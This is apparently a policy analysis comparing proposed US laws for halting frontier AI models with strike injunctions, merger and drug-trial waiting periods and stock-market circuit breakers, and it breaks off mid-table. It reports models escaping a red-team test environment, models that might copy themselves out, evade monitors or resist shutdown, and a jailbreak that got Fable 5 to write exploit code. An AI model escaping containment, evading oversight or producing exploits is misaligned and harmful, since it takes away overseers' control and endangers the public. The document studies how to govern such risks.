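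That exclusion makes it uncertain whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test. OpenAI could have claimed the exclusion, and the government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the models had left. The printed text is dated July 13, ten days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, so they probably wrote it before they knew about the breach. The more capable of the two models was also a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The bill covers companies that offer a system to outsiders, but it does not make clear whether an order could also reach their unreleased systems. The text also does not mention training among the things an order may stop. Lieu has said that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

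An order would take effect at once. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would have to comply in the meantime. No answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order being issued. The text doesn't specify when an order ends or what the company must do to have it lifted.

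Enforcement may be weaker than the fine of $20 million a day suggests. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more than $20 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the model down, although the Attorney General could also sue for a court order. The bill also forgives any violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. As written, that could excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, so the Secretary might not learn of it for two weeks.

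**The FRONTIER Act.** Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also introduced their bill on July 23. Its emergency procedure is the most complete of the five. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it begins such a training run, so the Secretary could presumably stop the run itself. The power would also cover a research prototype above that threshold.

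The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the risk had passed. The Secretary would both write the conditions and decide whether the developer had met them. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

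One weakness is that the threshold is a fixed number of operations. Commerce could raise it by rule, but no power to lower it appears in the summary. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, a dangerous model could fall outside the emergency power.

After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted to add to the July version language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan later revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals before Congress. It keeps a power to block dangerous models and, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December.

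### The SAFE AI Act and a limit on growth

The SAFE AI Act comes from Jacobs, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three proposals, one of which is Senator Adam Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency orders to halt.

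The draft contains a separate power that doesn't depend on an emergency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. It could also require them to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

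A bound on growth is pacing in the sense used in the laboratory employees' July statement, and it would be the first such power in a federal bill. Officials can't issue an emergency order until someone can describe a danger, but they could apply a bound on growth while every existing model looked safe, on the theory that the danger lies in how quickly the next ones arrive. They could also use it to slow the work without stopping it, which a strike injunction cannot do.

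CAISI would first need a way to measure growth in capabilities, and developers could dispute any measure it chose. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check but less exact, because a better training method can raise a model's abilities with no additional input.

Timing is the other difficulty. Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the power to bound growth is among those measures, CAISI could not use it until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026. Some delay is reasonable, since the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards. In the meantime, the Secretary could stop a model before the evaluators best placed to advise on that decision had started work.

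### How narrow the trigger should be

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the company confirmed this the same day. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded the stated levels of harm, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

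Advocates of AI safety objected strongly. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft's levels of harm, which Anthropic had taken from California law, are almost the same as those in the FRONTIER Act, which many of the same people preferred. The two texts differ much more over who has to be convinced and when.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and the developer contest the order afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft requires a judge to agree before anything stops. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the company's models. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed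 out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge who reached this step would already be aware of the danger, but the instruction still favours the developer.

Hashim reports that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The evaluators, who would be the government's main source of information, could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

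Anthropic has reasons to fear a law that lets officials order a halt on loosely defined grounds. The digital rights group EFF says the Trump administration has repeatedly singled out the company for arbitrary sanctions. According to EFF, Anthropic resisted government demands to use its models for autonomous killing and for spying on Americans, and the government responded by designating it a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred agencies and contractors from doing business with it. A court suspended the sanctions. An official who can halt a company's main product based on a personal judgment of danger has considerable influence over the company, even without issuing an order.

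*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino compared the procedure with the urgent orders that courts can issue over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He wrote that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic was willing to reconsider the levels of harm and would rewrite the language on state law. Cimino also said that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, which seems to conflict with reports that the draft bars every other agency from suspending a model.

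Mowshowitz replied that workplaces and chemicals pose ordinary dangers, where officials can weigh harms against benefits, but a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz therefore argued that the government should take a model down first and debate the decision later. Mowshowitz added that Cimino's own example supports acting fast, because the workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. The Commerce Department had already restricted Fable 5 without any such procedure, so Mowshowitz thought a formal one that companies could quickly challenge would be better for everyone.

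The case for acting first is stronger for short orders than for long ones. A company can recover from losing two weeks to a false alarm, but if a model copies itself onto outside machines during two weeks of litigation, no one may be able to stop it. After several months, the harm to the company and its users is much greater, and the government has had time to gather evidence. The FRONTIER Act's two stages reflect this difference, since the provisional order requires less proof and lapses sooner. The Kill Switch Act instead varies the severity of the order, allowing officials to respond to a mild incident with a mild measure, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities. If a bill has a single standard for every kind of order, that standard has to be high enough to justify the most drastic one.

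Even a low threshold may not help if the danger must be imminent. A President can see a dockworkers' strike coming months ahead because union contracts expire on known dates, but nobody knows in advance when a model will learn to evade its monitors. The Hugging Face breach came nowhere near 50 deaths, so to act on it under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to find that the same models posed a present or impending risk of something far worse. The Kill Switch Act handles this better because loss of control is enough to justify an order.

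### The bills beside the strike procedure

Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the summary of the FRONTIER Act includes a separate fact-finding body like the board of inquiry in the 80-day strike procedure. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department that issues the order would also investigate the incident and could demand documents and testimony. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the very largest developers to retain a licensed verification organization with access to unredacted records at any time. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

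A verification organization that had worked inside a company for months should know far more than the strike board of 2002 could learn in a day. But it would depend on the developer for its contract, whereas a strike board depends on neither side. The FRONTIER Act addresses this conflict of interest with licensing and a yearly government report on whether these organizations are independent of the industry. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would avoid the conflict, but they would work for the department whose Secretary decides on a halt, which makes it more important to publish a report of their findings.

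Anthropic's draft is closest to the strike procedure in the role it gives a court, since both require a judge's approval before anything stops. Strike cases offer some evidence that this need not take too long. Approval took only a day in the 2002 port dispute, although the union's appeal in the 1959 steel strike kept the mills shut for weeks. A law requiring a judge's approval could avoid that delay by making a temporary order binding during the appeal.

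Strike law also suggests that prior approval is a weak check when judges rely on the government's account. Courts granted all 25 injunctions that the government sought up to 1968, and Justice Douglas complained of a rubber stamp. Anthropic's phrase "without deference" would address that problem, but a judge would have to settle technical questions in an emergency with little help. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would review the case later and have a written finding, and perhaps a hearing record, to examine. In September, Senate leaders were negotiating another version that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had not yet settled how much power the government would have.

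Unlike the strike law, the Kill Switch Act sets no end date. An order could last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down, so a company might face something close to a ban that nobody had decided to impose. The FRONTIER Act does set end dates. If a final order followed a full provisional one, the two would last 135 days, and the Secretary could then renew the halt by making a new finding. Renewal suits AI better than the strike law's automatic expiry, because a dangerous model could still be dangerous after 80 days. But the summary mentions no limit on the number of renewals, and the official who ordered the halt would also make each new finding.

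## Waiting periods before mergers, drug trials and model releases

A waiting period applies to every activity of a certain kind before it begins, so it doesn't depend on someone noticing a danger in time and proving it, as an emergency order does. The company tells the government what it plans to do, waits a set time, and goes ahead unless officials object. For AI, developers would have to submit every major new model for review, including models that nobody suspects are dangerous.

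Officials would then learn about a model in time to act, and they could review it without anyone first having to accuse the company of threatening lives. The drawback is that harmless models would be delayed along with dangerous ones. The AI reviews described below don't appear to be modeled on merger or drug law, but regulators in both fields have dealt with this problem for decades.

### Why merging companies have to wait

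Before 1976, American companies could complete a merger first and argue about its legality afterwards, and they often did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) enforce merger law. According to their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, consumers were harmed while the litigation dragged on, and even when the government proved that a merger was unlawful, courts were often unwilling to undo it. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act moved the examination to before the deal closes, without changing which mergers are illegal.

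If a deal is large enough, the buyer and seller usually file forms about the transaction, their businesses and their industry. They must then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer (a cash bid made directly to shareholders) or a sale in bankruptcy. They can ask for early termination, which ends the wait as soon as the agencies are satisfied. If the agencies don't act, the parties may close the deal when the waiting period ends.

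If one of the agencies wants to know more, it can issue a second request for information and documents before the 30 days are up. The companies then can't close until both have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed (10 for a cash tender offer). They have no deadline for complying, so the length of the wait depends largely on how much the agency asks for and how quickly they produce it. Most deals face only the 30-day wait, but significant merger investigations have in recent years averaged around a year from the announcement of the deal, according to Dechert, a law firm that tracks them.

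After its review, the agency still can't forbid the merger. It has to sue, and a judge may disagree. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' plan to buy JenaValve, the only other company with clinical trials under way for a particular heart-valve device. A court temporarily blocked the deal, and the companies abandoned it. The FTC also sued to stop GTCR, an investment firm, from buying the medical coatings maker Surmodics. The court ruled against the FTC, but the lawsuit prompted the defendants to sell part of a competing coatings business that GTCR already owned.

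### What happened to two thousand deals

The figures for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, show how quickly the number of deals under scrutiny shrinks.

| Stage | Deals | Share of the adjusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the agencies | 2,006 | |
| Adjusted base: deals in which a second request was legally possible | 1,944 | 100% |
| Assigned to one agency for an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
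| Second request issued | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action against a reported deal | 16 | 0.8% |

At the third step, which officials call "clearance", one agency leaves the investigation to the other; neither has approved the deal. The agencies count an enforcement action in the year they first make it public, so an action in the last row may have followed a second request issued the year before, which the row above would not include. They took 18 actions, two of them against deals that nobody had reported under the act. Five of the 18 began as contested lawsuits, and another five began with a settlement between the agencies and the companies. After officials raised concerns, the companies abandoned four other deals and restructured four more.

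About nine in ten deals went through the wait without any investigation, and more than 99 percent faced no enforcement action. A month is a small part of the time it takes to arrange and complete a large merger, and the companies can keep running their separate businesses in the meantime. A critic could still call this a great deal of waiting for 16 objections, but that count leaves out the mergers that companies never proposed because they knew regulators would review them.

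Size is a rough guide to which deals deserve attention. Four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion drew a second request, but so did four of the 286 worth between $150 million and $200 million. None of the 195 deals in the next bracket up did. A rule that made only the very largest deals wait would have missed most of the deals that drew second requests.

The number of investigations seems to depend on the agencies' capacity as well as on the number of suspicious deals. Between fiscal 2020 and 2021, the adjusted number of deals more than doubled, from 1,580 to 3,413, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. In 2022, the agencies issued 47 second requests for 3,029 deals. They probably had about the same number of lawyers and economists throughout and could not investigate twice as many deals, though the extra deals may have been unusually harmless.

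The agencies have varied widely in how often they grant early termination of the waiting period. They granted roughly three-quarters of requests from 2016 to 2020, eight out of almost 3,000 from 2022 to 2024, and 265 out of 911 in 2025. Congress had not changed the length of the wait, but a harmless deal that might have closed after two weeks in 2019 had to wait the full 30 days in 2023. If an AI law let officials shorten the wait for low-risk models without specifying when they must do so, the actual length of the wait would depend on who held the office.

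### Closing early, and deals too small to report

A company that closes a deal before the wait ends, or fails to report one it should have, is liable for up to $53,088 a day. A full year of that comes to about $19 million, a little less than an AI company would owe for a single day under the Kill Switch Act. Actual penalties also tend to be modest. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, or 0.4 percent of the price of a $1.4 billion takeover, because the target had let the buyers run significant parts of its daily operations before the deal closed. The biggest pending case is against the investment firm KKR, which the DOJ accuses of altering and withholding documents in its filings and sometimes failing to file at all. The maximum penalty in that case exceeds $650 million.

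Lawyers call the oil companies' offence gun jumping. The rule against it matters more than the size of the fine suggests, because without it two companies could formally wait while doing everything the wait was meant to prevent. The same problem arises with AI models, because a developer can start using a new model long before releasing it.

Deals below a minimum size also fall outside the system. Companies don't have to report them to the government, though the deals can still be illegal. In 2025 the agencies raised the minimum from $119.5 million to $126.4 million, an annual adjustment tied to the growth of the economy.

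In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann studied a legal change that took effect in 2001 and raised the threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million. Among the deals that no longer had to be reported, investigations fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. The legal test for those mergers stayed the same, but they were less likely to be checked before they closed. The rise is therefore good evidence that the filing requirement had been deterring companies, and that counting a review's objections can greatly understate its benefits.

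If a review covered only AI models above a set threshold, such as an amount of training computation, developers would probably put more effort into models just below it. Staying below the threshold may be easier for a developer than for a merging company, which can't choose the size of the business it wants to buy.

A review also depends on what the applicant must submit. The merger agencies introduced a longer form in February 2025 because they had concluded that the nearly 50-year-old version gave them too little information about modern deals. A federal court threw out the new form a year later, and an appeals court refused to reinstate it while the government appealed. If updating a merger form takes half a century, a statute that specified which tests an AI developer must submit would quickly be out of date. Congress would do better to give the agency clear power to revise the list.

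### The wait before a first human trial

Drug law also sets a 30-day wait but gives officials more power at the end of it. Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with its laboratory and animal data, manufacturing information and trial plan. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees, unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. A hold is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way.

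The FDA can impose a hold on a drug trial without suing anyone. It can do so if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. The agency has to explain its reasons in writing. Once the company has answered all the objections, the FDA has 30 days to respond. Before a hold, a company can proceed if the FDA doesn't respond, but after one, the trial can't go ahead until the agency says so, even if the 30 days have passed.

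Holds are much more common than second requests. FDA staff reviewed a year of new applications from the early 2010s and found that the agency had put roughly one in ten on hold. That rate suggests that the review catches real deficiencies, and it is low enough that most companies can plan around the 30 days. We can't infer from it how many volunteers the holds protected, because nobody runs the stopped trials to see what harm they would have done.

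The power to stop a trial for lack of information looks especially useful for AI. The emergency bills would mostly require an official to show that a model is dangerous, but the developer usually has most of the evidence. Under a rule like the FDA's, a developer that had not tested whether its model could break out of a sandbox would have to wait until it had run the test, and the government would not have to prove anything about the model.

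The FDA can also impose a partial hold, which might allow a trial at low doses but not at high ones. The equivalent for AI could be a release limited to selected customers, and the US government has already tried something like it.

### The voluntary review ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, the White House had scrapped an earlier draft in May that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before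 the release to those partners, which may happen weeks before the public release.

The review applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates using classified tests of their ability to attack and defend computer systems. A model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses, or at hiding its intentions from its developer, would not qualify on that ground. The order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days were not enough to find the risks.

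Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

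Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, which the developer keeps on its own or rented servers, and does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and a log of everyone who used it. Axios does not make clear whether these are the developer's employees or the government's. If they are the developer's, the review would restrict internal use as well as release, which would make it much more demanding than it sounds.

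The exclusion of open models is strange if the purpose is to catch problems while something can still be done about them. Congress made merging companies wait because completed mergers were hard to undo. A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours but cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the case for waiting is strongest for the models that the framework leaves out. The government may have good reasons for the exclusion, such as not wanting to hold back American open models while Chinese ones spread, but it has not published them.

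The AI review is also more secretive than merger review. The FTC and DOJ keep companies' filings confidential but publish the size thresholds, the rules and yearly statistics, so a company can tell in advance whether it has to wait, and an outsider can check how often the agencies object. Some secrecy about AI tests makes sense, because developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen and attackers could learn from the results. Those reasons don't explain why the list of trusted partners, or the procedure for a company that disagrees with the reviewers, should be secret.

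### Eighteen days of restrictions on Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much less voluntary method. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

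On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order did not explicitly require a worldwide halt, which resulted partly from the limits of Anthropic's systems. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily before the order, and that the company's chief executive had resisted.

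The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product.

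On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks.

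Anthropic's evidence makes it doubtful that the halt made anyone safer. The company reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones from itself and its competitors, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the 18 days without Fable 5 did not hinder attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not released its own analysis, so outsiders can't settle the matter. But the government clearly decided very quickly, three days after it learned of the models' release.

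Members of both parties complained about the procedure. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked the department what standards and evidence it had applied (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August five senators sent a longer letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, but they wanted to know how a company would get notice, submit technical evidence, fix the problem and appeal. They concluded that a predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

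The senators were especially worried that customers who couldn't rely on American models would switch to Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June 12 order. Share prices move for many reasons, so this isn't strong evidence, but the concern is reasonable. A hospital can plan for a model that arrives 30 days late more easily than for one that is withdrawn without warning. A fixed waiting period would therefore address the senators' concern better than either an emergency power or the current practice.

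### How voluntary the review is now

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, although it had planned a general launch. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration wanted to approve access customer by customer. The administration agreed to a broad launch on July 8, twelve days later.

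The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a review is voluntary in name only when the government has just punished a competitor. The center, a liberal think tank, thinks this contradicts the order's statement that it creates no mandatory licence. There may be no legal contradiction, since that statement limits only one section of the order and the export controls appear to rest on a separate statute. The think tank is surely right about the incentives, though. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had seen its main rival lose two products overnight.

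The center worries more about favouritism. Because the rules are secret, an administration could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's, or give one political party's staff early access before an election. The center doesn't offer evidence that this has happened. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

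After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to help the evaluators, and said that such rules should become binding regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Current practice is a mixture of company promises, an unpublished framework and the precedent of the June dispute. Both of the 2026 restrictions ended within 30 days, which suggests that a month can be enough to resolve a specific, known concern. Looking for unknown problems in a new model may take longer.

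### Who has to act when the clock runs out

The length of a wait gets most of the attention, but it may matter more what happens if the reviewers haven't finished.

| | The wait | If officials say nothing | What officials must do to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 30 days, and 30 more after both companies comply with a second request | The companies may close | Sue, and persuade a court |
| First human drug trial | 30 days | The trial may start | Impose a clinical hold |
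| AI review under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days, if the developer takes part | The developer may release | The order gives them no power to do so |
| MONITOR Act | Until officials approve | The developer presumably may not release | Withhold approval |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, as part of a "major AI safety package", according to text reproduced by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that it would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Strictly speaking, this is a licensing rule rather than a waiting period.

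If a regulator's silence counts as approval, a shortage of reviewers lets dangerous models through. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made this criticism of a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center. Under the proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute wrote that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The merger figures for 2021 and 2022 support that concern. A developer could also gain by submitting a model at a busy time, or by sending reviewers more documents than they could read before the deadline.

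If a model cannot be released until a regulator approves it, a shortage of reviewers delays harmless models too. Reviewers would also have a reason to be slow, because they would be blamed for approving a model that caused a disaster, while few people would hear about a useful model that arrived four months late. An approval rule needs a deadline and some consequence for missing it, such as automatic referral to a court, or it could become a moratorium that nobody voted for.

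The drug system sets different defaults for different stages. A first trial, which exposes a few closely watched volunteers, may start if the FDA doesn't respond, but selling the drug to the public requires the agency's approval. An AI law could similarly allow a limited release of a closed model if the regulator doesn't respond, but require approval for the release of an open model, because that release can't be undone. A general release of a closed model is a harder case. The developer can withdraw the model, but users will still know about any vulnerabilities they have already found with it.

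In either case, reviewers should be able to pause the waiting period until the developer provides what they asked for. The second request in merger review works this way, which removes most of the benefit of stalling.

### Whether release is too late

The more basic objection to all of these reviews is that the wait comes at the wrong point. A wait before release would not have covered the research prototype in the Hugging Face breach, for example. A model that a company uses to build its successors can also have large effects even if no outsider uses it.

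A developer waiting for permission to release a model may already have thousands of copies working on the company's code. Merger law would treat this as gun jumping. Internal use does no harm if the concern is that the model might help strangers write malware, because they don't have it. But if the concern is that the model might escape, or speed up AI research faster than anyone can supervise, a wait before release comes too late, because those risks begin with internal use.

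Federal review currently tends to happen late in development. The June order allows developers to consult the government about models still under development, but Axios reported that in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This was sensible because an early version may differ substantially from the finished product and may not have its safeguards yet. The Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, was a flaw in the safeguards, so testing the model before they were added could not have found it.

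The two kinds of risk therefore seem to need reviews at different times. Safeguards against misuse are best tested near release. The model's own behaviour, including whether it resists shutdown or tries to leave its test environment, needs testing before the company gives the model access to the internet or important internal systems. Drug law again puts the first wait before any volunteer takes the drug, which may be years before the company has anything to sell.

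An early wait would be harder to write into law. Mergers and product launches happen on particular days, but a model changes continually during training, and developers try many versions that they soon discard. A 30-day wait before each version would stop most research. The law would have to specify a rare, easily verified event, such as the first time a model above a certain level of ability can act on the company's live systems without a person approving each step. The draft SAFE AI Act would use a similar trigger by having government evaluators test models before internal deployment. Evaluators working inside the company could see when the event occurred, whereas an agency that waits for a filing would have to rely on the developer to report it.

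## Automatic halts: stock market circuit breakers and AI capability thresholds

An emergency order requires an official to decide to act, and officials often put that decision off. President Eisenhower waited nearly three months in the 1959 steel strike, and President Biden never sought an injunction in the 2024 dock strike. Regulators can instead tie a halt to a measurement. They choose a threshold while things are calm, and the activity stops when the measurement reaches it, whether or not any official wants it to.

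US stock exchanges have had a rule for automatic trading halts since 1988. AI researchers have proposed halts that would begin when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities or a training run grows too large. They don't appear to have taken the idea from stock markets, but the exchanges have a record, which the AI proposals lack, of what happens when an automatic halt takes effect.

### How a circuit breaker works

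On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by more than 20 percent. Nicholas Brady led a presidential task force on the crash. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a panel of exchanges and trading firms, quotes the task force's main argument. Parts of the market had stopped working during the crash, which had in effect halted trading in a disorderly way. The task force thought planned, coordinated halts were far better than halts caused by "chaos and system failure."

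That argument carries over to AI fairly well, since the Commerce Department had to improvise when it wanted to restrict Fable 5.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved the first circuit breakers in 1988 and has changed them several times since. The history below comes from the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) and the working group's report.

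| Year | Triggers | Length of halt | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow down 250 or 400 points (then 12 or 19 percent) | 1 hour or 2 hours | The 1987 crash |
| 1996 | The same | 30 or 60 minutes | Exchanges could process large orders faster |
| 1997 | Dow down 350 or 550 points (then about 5.4 or 8.5 percent) | 30 or 60 minutes | Share prices had risen so far that 250 points was only 4.5 percent |
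| 1998 | Dow down 10, 20 or 30 percent | 30 minutes to the rest of the day, depending on the hour | The halts of October 1997 |
| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7, 13 or 20 percent | 15 minutes, 15 minutes or the rest of the day | The "flash crash" of May 2010 |

The SEC made the 2012 rule permanent in March 2022. Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 p.m., so that the market can close in an orderly way at 4 p.m. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day, whenever it happens.

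The S&P 500 closed at about 2,711 on the Friday before March 16, 2020. That set Monday's three circuit-breaker triggers at about 2,521 (a 7 percent fall), 2,359 (13 percent) and 2,169 (20 percent). Anyone could calculate these levels in advance, and People's Pundit Daily's *Futures Indicate Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Could Halt Trading* (2020) listed all three. The index crossed the first at 9:30:01, one second after the market opened, and the exchanges began to reopen at 9:45:01. Later that day it fell as far as 12.18 percent, to about 2,381, which was about 22 points above the second trigger.

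Computers check the index every second and send out the halt messages, but people still do some of the work. In March 2020, staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where investors trade futures contracts tied to the index, halted trading manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in those minutes. Other exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that had gone through despite the halts.

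The SEC also has a discretionary power that works more like an emergency order. It can suspend trading in a single security for up to 10 business days if it believes the public interest and investor protection require it, for example because a company's public statements look false. Someone at the agency has to notice the problem and form an opinion, and the suspension casts suspicion on that company. A circuit breaker doesn't single out any company, because it stops trading in more than 9,000 securities at once, including those of companies that are doing well.

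### What happened when trading stopped

The Dow first hit a trigger on October 27, 1997. At 2:36 p.m. it was down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for half an hour. After the market reopened, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the exchanges closed for the day. SEC staff concluded that the triggers were much too low. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign in 1997 that the market was running out of buyers. The halt may have added to the selling, because traders knew that a second one was close and would shut them out until the next day.

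The rule that followed was too hard to trigger. On May 6, 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 percent and recovered within minutes, without reaching the new 10 percent threshold. A slightly larger fall wouldn't have stopped trading either, because most of the drop came after 2:30 p.m., when the first-level halt no longer applied.

After that crash, exchanges introduced automatic pauses of a few minutes for individual stocks whose prices moved too far too fast. On August 24, 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening, and the exchanges paused hundreds of stocks and funds, some of them repeatedly, although the market as a whole never reached its 7 percent trigger. A halt that covers only some activity can disrupt the activity that continues. Traders struggled that day to value funds whose holdings had stopped trading, because a fund's price depends on the shares it holds.

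The current market-wide rule went unused until the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 hit the 7 percent trigger four times in ten days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
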